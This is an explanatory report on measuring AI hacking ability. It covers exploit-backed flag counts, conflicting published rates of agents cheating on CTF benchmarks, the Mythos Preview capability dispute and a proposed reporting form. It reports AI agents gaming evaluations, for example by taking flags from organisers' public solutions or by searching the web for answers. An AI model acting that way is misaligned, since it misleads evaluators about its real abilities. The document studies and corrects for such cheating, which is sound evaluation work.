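The CTF-ABACUS system puts the steps of a run in order and looks for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. It counts a flag as backed by an exploit only if the attack came first. Two AI judges from different companies labelled the steps, and security researchers rechecked 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had.

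The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| After an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| By working it out, with no visible attack | 10.9% |
| With neither kind of evidence | 16.2% |

Many cases in the middle group probably reflect real skill. In a cryptography puzzle, for instance, an agent may calculate the flag in its reasoning. People checked every case in this group by hand.

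Of the 171 flags in the last group, 151 were exposed, so the agent could read them without an attack. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one Cybench run, a network fault kept Opus 4.8 from reaching its target, so it found the contest organisers' public solution and took the flag from there. In an InterCode run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it called the puzzle "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

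For these models and puzzles, poor puzzle design affected the scores far more than visible recall did. Milner and colleagues identified nine flags that a model had recalled from training. But their method can only detect recall of the flag itself. If a model remembers how to solve a puzzle and then carries out the attack, the record looks as if the model worked out the solution itself.

The share of flags backed by an exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest-scoring benchmark. The 64% share on InterCode-CTF may somewhat understate how often agents solved its puzzles legitimately, since some require little more than running a file. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate solution to a trivial puzzle can look like a shortcut.

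Counting only flags backed by an exploit also changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.88 on Cybench and about zero on the Hack The Box set.

All six models lost between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points, so two models could swap places overall only if their original scores were within about five points of each other. The stricter count mainly shows that the original scores were too close to rank the models reliably.

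Simpler checks do not work well. Milner and colleagues tried classifying flags by keywords in the command that first revealed them. This method picked out 28.2% of the flags backed by an exploit and 29.0% of those with no supporting evidence, so it barely distinguished the two groups. The same command can be careful analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what came before it.

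For grader gaming and similar shortcuts, evaluators can avoid some of this investigation by planting the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to command-line tasks in a way that lets software detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but it misses any shortcut the designer didn't think of.

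### From 0.3% to 37%

Published estimates of cheating differ as widely as the scores they are meant to correct. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of Cybench logs, and that Meerkat, an earlier audit, found it in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). Their own figure is 37.1%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for five models in AISI's tests, with 475 runs each.

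| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful cheating | All runs | About 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Successful cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| AISI | Any attempt | All runs | 7.8 to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successful runs with cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Any attempt | All runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successful runs with cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |

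The last three rows describe the same 506 runs. Dividing the 78 cheated passes by all runs instead of by passes lowers the rate from 37.1% to 15.4%. CAISI's 0.3% is also a share of all runs, so 15.4% is the fairer comparison. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, so the choice of denominator explains only part of the gap.

Web tools probably explain much of the difference. Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine, and 96% of the runs with cheating involved the web. CAISI's agents could get online only by writing commands or code.

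The two studies also tested mostly different models. In CAISI's review, only o3 and GPT-5 found solutions online, and CAISI describes them as more recent and more capable than the rest. Dreadnode tested mostly newer models. The only model in both studies is DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither study found it using an online solution. But newer models don't always cheat more. AISI and Kouremetis and colleagues both looked for a link between ability and cheating, and neither found a clear one.

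Studies also define cheating differently. Kouremetis and colleagues count a web search that includes the contest's name as cheating, even if it finds nothing useful. Meerkat counted only runs in which the agent had actually used a published solution or tampered with the tests. Some of Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes may therefore be puzzles that the agent solved itself after a fruitless search.

The prompt can change the estimate as much as any of these. Under Dreadnode's detailed rule, cheated passes fell from 15.4% of all runs to 2.2%, with the same models, puzzles and tools. An evaluator whose standard prompt already forbids lookups will find much less cheating than one whose prompt doesn't mention them.

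Milner and colleagues found no supporting evidence for 31% of Cybench flags. This does not confirm Dreadnode's 37%. The two figures measure different things, because the puzzle itself exposed most of the unsupported flags across Milner and colleagues' four benchmarks.

Readers can't use any of these rates to correct scores from other evaluations. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported near-perfect Cybench scores for Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating, and they found no such audits in other companies' reports on hacking tests. But most of the cheating that Dreadnode recorded could not have happened in those tests if the agents had no web access.

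### Reports that the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported a large improvement. Cawley (2026) wrote in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were "far less likely to cheat" on complex tasks. The source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. One test measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios.

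GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors", 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures compare companies and don't show that new models in general cheat less than old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

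Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, so the low rates may not carry over to hacking tests, where an agent has more practice at getting around restrictions and often more to find. The opportunity to cheat makes a large difference. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses isolated tasks without internet access, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut in it. In Dreadnode's test, six other Claude models had web search and tried to cheat in 44.2% of runs when nobody had told them not to, the highest rate of any company's models.

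## Work through two real disagreements

These checks can help with two disagreements about Claude Mythos Preview. The first is over its success rate on a single program, V8, for which the published figures are 44%, 21% and 9%. The second is over whether the model was a leap in hacking ability, as Anthropic said, or an ordinary step with a lot of publicity.

### Three success rates on V8

In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) with the heap sandbox on. In ExploitGym, it exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws (21%) with the defences off, and 17 (9%) after the researchers switched them on. So the highest score came from a well-defended target. Luck in the choice of flaws is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% Wilson intervals don't overlap. They are 30 to 59% for ExploitBench and 15 to 27% for ExploitGym without defences.

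| Difference | ExploitBench | ExploitGym (V8 flaws) | Score it probably raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success check | Attacker's own code runs in V8's main thread, three times out of three | Any code execution that reveals the flag, through the assigned flaw | Unclear |
| Flaws | 41, known or strongly suspected to permit code execution | 185, with no such filter | ExploitBench |
| Defences | On | Off for the 21%, on for the 9% | ExploitGym's 21% |
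| Agent sees the correction | Yes | No | ExploitBench |
| Agent has a crashing input | Only if the correction includes one | Yes | ExploitGym, slightly |
| Scaffold | Plain runner | Claude Code with extra instructions | Probably ExploitGym |
| Attempts | Best of three | One | ExploitBench |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours | Probably ExploitBench |
| Public write-ups of exploits | Exist | Not widely available | ExploitBench |

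The choice of flaws probably matters a lot. Cheng and colleagues write that ExploitBench's flaws come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, a list of V8 flaws of interest to exploit writers. Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidates from the public bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and kept the 185 that they could reproduce. People reported some of these, and an automatic testing service found the others. Models did better on the flaws that people had reported, which tend to be more serious, while many of the automatically found crashes can't be turned into exploits.

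The benchmarks differ less in whether agents get a crashing input than they seem to. ExploitBench doesn't supply a crashing input separately, but Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many of the corrections include a test that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues took their crashing inputs for the automatically found flaws from the same kind of test. An ExploitBench agent may therefore often have had both the crashing input and the correction, while an ExploitGym agent had only the input.

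The difference in success checks could make scores higher on either benchmark. ExploitBench rejects attacks that work only some of the time, and ExploitGym rejects attacks that use the wrong flaw. ExploitBench might accept some attacks that use the wrong flaw. Lee and Brumley say its test for code execution runs on the faulty version of V8, which may contain other old flaws. Wang and colleagues don't break down their flag counts by type of software, so the model's score on V8 when any flaw counts is unknown.

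### How much of the gap the differences explain

Two adjustments close the gap between 44% and 21%. The 44% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of three runs succeeded. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview achieved code execution, the median was two successful runs out of three, so at least 28 of its 123 runs (23%) succeeded. Only 41 runs (33%) gained control over memory outside the sandbox, so code execution can hardly have been more common. The single-run rate on ExploitBench was therefore between 23% and 33%.

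The denominator of ExploitGym's 21% includes flaws that nobody could exploit. If 60 to 70% of the V8 flaws permit code execution, as estimated for the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview exploited 29 to 34% of those. That is about the same as its single-run rate on ExploitBench.

But ExploitBench had the sandbox on and showed the agent the fix, while ExploitGym did neither in this comparison. Seeing the fix may have helped the agent about as much as the sandbox hindered it. The scaffold, the time limit or public write-ups could also have offset the sandbox's effect. The published results can't separate these effects because nobody has reported running the same V8 flaws in both set-ups.

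ExploitGym's 9% was measured differently, because Mythos Preview retried only the 38 flaws it had already exploited. It exploited 17 of them again (45%), and the 147 it did not retry count as failures. Each of the 17 also required two successes, whereas ExploitBench required one success in three attempts. If the model repeats its successes two times out of three, it would have exploited about 25 of the 38 again with nothing changed, and the defences would account for only about eight of the 21 failures on retry.

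ExploitGym's two-hour limit probably lowered the 9% further. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview gained control over memory outside the sandbox, it took about 125 minutes on average to do so, and it still had to take over the program. Many of those runs would have failed under a two-hour limit. The limit mattered less with the defences off, when successful runs averaged 55 minutes.

A fair comparison would be relatively easy to set up. ExploitGym can show the agent the fix and switch on the defences, so someone could run all 185 flaws with those settings, three attempts each and no time limit. The remaining gap would mostly come from differences in the flaws, the scaffold and the success check.

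Both results probably come from the same version of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic ran the trials for both benchmarks within weeks of each other, but neither paper confirms this. Wang and colleagues list an exact version for almost every other model but leave the entry for Mythos Preview blank, and Lee and Brumley name no version. Epoch AI attributes the ExploitBench result to the version released to selected organisations in April.

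### Anthropic's claim

The larger dispute began on 7 April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Its examples included flaws in two operating systems, a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. Anthropic said the model had found the FreeBSD flaw and written a working exploit for it without human help.

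Most of the flaws were still secret, so outsiders could not check them. Anthropic published hashes (short fingerprints) of some of them, so anyone will be able to confirm later that it had the details in April.

Some coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin withdrew his description of the model as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had based it on reports of serious flaws in every major system. But breaking in usually requires combining several flaws, and Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this against an up-to-date Windows, Mac or Linux machine.

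### Small models and selected code

The most widely discussed challenge came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to eight inexpensive models, most of them free to download. Each model had one attempt and no tools.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how the code handles very large numbers. One model worked out the whole flaw and another only part of it. A model that had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw declared the OpenBSD code safe. Fort concluded that ability varies unpredictably from task to task, and that the advantage in this field comes more from the system around a model than from the model itself.

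Critics replied that Fort had already done the hardest part. Someone given only the ten lines that read the name can easily find the missing length check in the museum's badge program, but it is much harder to find for someone who has all the museum's software and doesn't know whether it contains a flaw. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's version of the task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort himself acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would do alone, and that some prompts had contained hints.

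A follow-up test supports the critics. Fort tested six models on both the faulty FreeBSD code and the corrected version, running each model three times per version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the corrected code. A model that calls most code vulnerable is likely to flag faulty code too, so the perfect score on the faulty code is by itself weak evidence that the models can recognise real flaws.

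If those rates held for a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, the models would report all ten along with about 6,700 false alarms. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because corrected code looks more like faulty code than most code does. Results also varied by model, and GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

Fort asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he did not test whether they could build an exploit. Several gave sensible outlines. The real exploit was too large for the space the flaw provides, so Mythos Preview delivered it in pieces. None of the small models proposed that solution, though some proposed others, which Fort didn't try out. His experiments therefore don't test Anthropic's claim about exploitation.

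### AISLE's reply

Fort answered the objection about selected code by searching whole systems. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner, a single Python file, that sends every part of a codebase to a cheap model. AISLE ran it over the entire FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, and it detected the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had showcased without anyone pointing it to the right function.

In *system over model tested mythos freebsd local openweight*, an outsider, clearbluejar, reports a similar result with models running on a local computer. The scanner seemed to miss the flaw at first and found it on a second run, among about 30 false alarms. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code reduced the false alarms to five and kept the real flaw.

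This is better evidence than the test on selected code, but clearbluejar knew the flaw was there. Unlike someone searching for an unknown flaw, clearbluejar had a reason to run the scanner again after an apparent miss and could easily pick out the real flaw from the false alarms.

New flaws don't have this problem. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher describes building a system in which one agent decides what to investigate next and assigns the work to specialised agents. The system used older Claude models and the open model GLM 5.1. It reproduced some of the frontier models' published findings and discovered new flaws in widely used software.

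Fort lists more than 180 confirmed CVEs that AISLE has found in over 30 projects, including all 12 in a single security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In the discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he complained that critics were confusing his "toy experiments" with this record. By June, he was claiming in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company, using widely available models, matched Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws.

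The record shows that older models in a good system can find serious flaws that experts had missed, but not that they are as good at finding them as Mythos Preview. A count of CVEs depends on how many projects a company searches, for how long and with how much money, and AISLE had been searching since mid-2025. AISLE also sells its system, so it benefits from the view that the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic benefits from the opposite view.

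### One flaw in curl

The curl library seemed to offer a neutral test of Mythos Preview. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and earlier posts. He accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it, and someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The 6 May report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug.

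Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He acknowledged that those tools had already found the easy bugs, and that curl was only one project.

Epoch AI read the result similarly, suggesting that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. Later events make this doubtful. Before the end of May, the curl team had confirmed twelve flaws for its next release, which was due to fix the one Mythos Preview had found. Other people had therefore found about eleven. By November the team had confirmed 81 for the year. Unless developers had only just introduced most of these, the scan missed many flaws.

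One scan by an unnamed person with an unknown budget is weak evidence about a model's limits, just as one attempt at a hacking puzzle is. But the scan does count against the idea that anyone could point Mythos Preview at a program and get a complete list of the program's flaws.

In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 security flaws in curl. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which model the service uses. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, so some of the 36 might have qualified in May. AISLE, which used curl to advertise its own system, reported that it had found six of the ten flaws awaiting publication on 28 August, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had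 found none.

### Two versions of one model

AISI, which had no product to sell, gave a more measured account, calling Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The model solved 73% of the expert CTF tasks. On The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, it completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. These results support the claim of a large improvement in breaking into networks and solving puzzles, but they provide little evidence about finding flaws in large programs, which was the point in dispute with AISLE.

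They also supported the argument that GPT-5.5 was just as good, because it scored 71.4% on the same expert tasks. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that outside tests suggested a specialised version of GPT-5.5 was equally good at finding bugs and writing exploits.

In its June review, Epoch AI attributed part of the confusion to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that selected organisations received on 7 April was much stronger. AISI's first evaluation found that the model could not finish Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial network. The April version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

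More computing power can raise a fixed model's score, but AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos under the same name. Axios described the change as Mythos "already improving on its own" and quoted AISI's remark that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases", so a reader could easily think that a fixed model had become more capable.

The other part of Epoch AI's explanation is that the early comparisons relied on nearly saturated tests, which could not have shown a large gap even for the April version.

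### How Epoch AI's index works

To measure the gap, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. The method adapts its general index of AI ability, which rests on a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is a model's ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common.

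The formula also shows why saturated tests mislead. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they score 95% and 98%, and a little random variation could reverse their order. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3, the same models score 50% and 73%.

Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescaled the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores to allow for faulty or impossible tasks. It found that any assumed maximum score of 50% or more on ExploitGym gave similar results.

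Differences in scoring rules distort an index like this less than they distort a direct comparison. If a benchmark gives every model 16 attempts, the fit rates it as an easier benchmark, and the models' ability estimates barely change. But the fit can't correct for a benchmark that tests models differently, as ExploitGym did when it gave extra instructions only to Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on the line would have reached the same ability in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5.

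Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench (Anthropic's smart contract test). Anthropic ran the model itself on all of these except AISI's ranges. The SCONE-Bench score is also weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI describes a set of 405 contracts and enters 100% for Mythos Preview, but Cheng and colleagues report that the model exploited every contract in an updated set of 12, with eight attempts at each. The other models' scores may come from the larger set.

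Anthropic was right about Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits, though, which doesn't depend on the index. In ExploitBench, an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, but giving GPT-5.5 more attempts didn't close the gap. Its 246 runs in the common scaffold, with and without coaching, cost about $14,500 in total, and none achieved code execution. One run on each of the 41 flaws with Mythos Preview would have cost about $8,400 and, at its single-run rate, succeeded on 9 to 14 of them.

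### Why more CVEs need not mean a better model

Epoch AI found no such evidence for discovery, because every public test of it was saturated or also measured something else. The closest test is a private Anthropic one in which a model has to find a flaw and cause at least a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, which is a real difference but much smaller than the gap in building exploits.

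Epoch AI therefore turned to the number of serious CVEs from 21 large organisations, which by May 2026 had reached about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. Because the number of flaws found depends on total spending as well as on flaws found per dollar, the count could have risen this much with an equally good model if the organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching. Anthropic had just begun to offer free use of its models, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak.

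Spending may not explain the whole rise, since each extra dollar usually buys fewer findings than the one before. But nobody has published what the organisations spent before and after April, so the model's share of the rise is unknown. Other people were also searching harder. The curl project was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate, from researchers who used many different models.

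Firefox's record partly separates the causes, because its developers had a new scaffold in place before they switched to Mythos Preview. By Wiblin's rough count, they fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March 2026 they used Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold, with help from Anthropic's staff, and the monthly number rose to about 65. In April they switched to Mythos Preview, which accounted for about 234 fixes. The number thus rose 2.6-fold with the scaffold and Opus 4.6, and a further 3.6-fold with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concluded that both changes mattered a great deal, though the April figure could also reflect a larger budget.

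Other reports don't separate the results by model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that it had found 75 bugs instead of its usual 5 to 10 a month, but it had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Settling the question would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same code, scaffold and spending limit, then having the software's maintainers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

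Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. The evidence for better judgement is mixed. The curl team found that most of the bugs in the May report were real, but only one of the five supposed security flaws was. XBOW, which sells AI-driven attack testing, wrote in a blog post that Axios quoted that the model was excellent at auditing source code but sometimes exaggerated the practical importance of what it found.

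## Report a result so that others can compare it

Missing details prolonged the dispute over Mythos Preview. The papers on ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't identify the exact version of the model, and nobody has published the budget for the curl scan. Such gaps are common in studies of hacking ability, and one sentence would fill most of them.

### What published studies leave out

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025 that describe 18 systems for attacking computers with language models. Every evaluation reports a success rate, but many leave out what a reader would need to interpret it. Only nine of the 18 list a limit on steps or time, and those limits range from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours. Six evaluations track how far an agent got before it failed, and one compares its agent with measured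 human performance. A few papers describe their tasks only by type of attack, so nobody else can rebuild them.

The review mostly covers small academic systems from the GPT-4 period and includes no AI companies' reports on their own models. Happe and Cito also wrote three of the 19 papers, including the one with the human comparison.

One review of published papers recommends at least five runs per model and a step limit of at least 32. These numbers come from averages in the papers it reviewed, so they reflect usual practice, which may not be enough. An agent that succeeds in two of five runs on a task has a 95% Wilson interval of 12 to 77% for its success rate. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, more than nine times the recommended minimum limit. The recommendations don't mention confidence intervals or the model's safeguards.

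### One setting can move a score by 80 points

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity question benchmarks. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions, including multiple-choice ones and requests to rate a flaw's severity. The audit shows how much a score can depend on settings that few readers see. It provides no evidence about how well models exploit flaws, because no model attacked anything.

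| Setting | Model | Score with one choice | Score with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies limited to 5 or 16 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Reply ends at the first line break, or when the model finishes | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Whole reply must match the answer, or only its beginning | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Unreadable replies count as wrong, or don't count | Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100% |

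In the first row, the benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for answers and found a few letters that happened to be right. In the last row, Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct.

These are the extreme cases. The first two faults each affected one model out of ten. Differences in how the scorer extracted the answer affected eight models, but the median effect was only 1.3 percentage points. Rankings changed more often. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. They acknowledge that other settings are also defensible.

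The researchers also looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. Sometimes the paper and the code disagreed. One paper specified random sampling of words, but its released script always chose the most likely word. That difference changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points.

These effects may differ in size in exploit tests, where an agent has many turns and can often recover from a failed command, but the same kinds of fault occur there. Palisade's agent failed eight of 85 puzzles because of InterCode-CTF's original way of reading commands, and OpenAI leaves six of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks out of its scores. A score near zero is therefore a reason to check for a broken setting or an active safety filter before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

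### What existing standards ask for

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), is the closest fit for hacking tests. Its three parts are task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A test has task validity if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. It has outcome validity if the scorer records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Either kind of validity can fail because the test is too lenient or too strict, as a test on the museum's badge program shows.

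| | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The flag is in a file that anyone can open | The flaw can't lead to the flag, however skilled the agent is |
| Outcome validity | The scorer accepts a crash as proof that the agent read the visitor records | The scorer stops a working exploit before it finishes |

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models, shows the checklist in use. Its researchers kept the final test data from the agent, used a separate program for scoring, and checked an AI auditor's judgements against those of people. They also reported how much results varied between runs and said the study's main gap was that it had no comparison with human researchers.

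*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a different standard, for AI companies' model reports. It lists 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of good reporting. Companies can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a finished report. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological tests, so a company could meet all 28 criteria and still describe its hacking tests vaguely.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part, is working on more general guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. Its practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. In August NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage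 method for organisations to design tests for their own needs. Such tests may suit a company choosing a product, but the method does little to make two companies' hacking scores comparable.

Nine countries and the European Union work on shared testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance still cited the AI 800-2 draft in July. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves tests of agents mostly to other documents, but it says scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same only if the goal is to compare models under equal conditions, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model can do. Evaluators who adjust a prompt to get better results should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

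### The US testing process due on 1 August

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, gave US agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The process would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By the same date, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

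The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not make clear whether the classified measuring process was ready. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

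Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for information about the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 identify partners cleared for early access to a model, and the government withheld them partly as confidential commercial information.

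Outsiders can't compare the government's results with anyone else's, even if the government is now measuring hacking ability carefully. A company could learn that its model is above the threshold, but readers of its report still wouldn't know which tasks or success rule produced that result.

### A form for reporting one result

None of the public standards is written for reports of hacking ability. The form below turns the main causes of disagreement into 11 entries.

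| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of the runs, and which safeguards were on |
| Tasks | Full list, number excluded, and reasons |
| Information | Everything the agent received about the flaw, including source code |
| Scaffold | Code or version number, prompts, tools, and any help that only some models had |
| Internet | Which sites and services the agent could reach |
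| Attempts and limits | Runs per task, how they combine into a score, and limits on tokens, turns, time and cost |
| Success rule | What the scorer checks, whether any route counts, and which mitigations are on |
| Achievable maximum | Number of tasks with a known solution, or an estimate |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the result of every run on every task |
| Log audit | How many runs someone checked, for what, and what they found |
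| Human baseline | Who tried the same tasks, under what limits, and how they did |

Each score needs its own form, because scores from the same paper often differ in some entries. ExploitGym's 157 and 226 successes, for example, differ only in the success rule. Readers can compare two scores by checking which entries differ between their forms. An entry of "not measured" is also useful, because it shows where the comparison might fail.

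Evaluators can probably help readers most by adding the result of every run on every task to their reports. Unlike a single percentage, these results let readers calculate a score for any number of attempts up to the number of runs, remove tasks that later turn out to be faulty, and compare two studies on only the tasks they share.

Berriche and colleagues also recommend keeping the models' raw outputs. If a scorer turns out to be faulty, the evaluator can correct the scores without running the model again. This helps most with old models, which their developers may have withdrawn.

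### The form filled in for the 2024 study

The study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws is a good test of the form because people still cite it and its critics complained about missing details. The table shows what Fang and colleagues reported and what they left out.

| Entry | Stated | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, with a knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023 | Exact version, dates of the runs, safeguards |
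| Tasks | All 15 flaws, and reasons for excluding others | Number excluded |
| Information | CVE description given for the 87%, withheld for the 7% | Wording of the prompt |
| Scaffold | General design, list of tools, 91 lines of code | The code |
| Internet | Web search allowed | Whether any sites were blocked |
| Attempts and limits | Pass@5 and the average success rate | Any limit on steps, time or tokens |
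| Success rule | Researchers judged each attack by hand | Criteria for each flaw |
| Achievable maximum | They reproduced every flaw, which implies 15 | Whether the agent's tools were enough for each |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Interval, and number of successes on each flaw |
| Log audit | Reasons for some failures | Whether successful runs used a public exploit |
| Human baseline | An estimate of 30 minutes per flaw | Measured times |

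The study reported its results better than many others of its time. It gives results with and without the description, for one attempt and for five, along with the cost. It also lists every task, which shows that two of the 15 flaws share a CVE number, so the sample is slightly less varied than it looks.

Readers can partly infer some of the missing information from other details. One successful run took 100 steps, so any step limit must have been at least 100. The exact version of GPT-4 is harder to determine. Happe and Cito list an exact version for the same group's later study of agent teams, but only "gpt-4" for this study.

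The paper also compares GPT-4 with two vulnerability scanners. Both found nothing, but the paper doesn't describe their settings. One of them, ZAP, has a baseline mode in which a scan stops after one minute by default. If Fang and colleagues used that mode, ZAP's 0% success rate is weak evidence that ordinary tools can't find these flaws.

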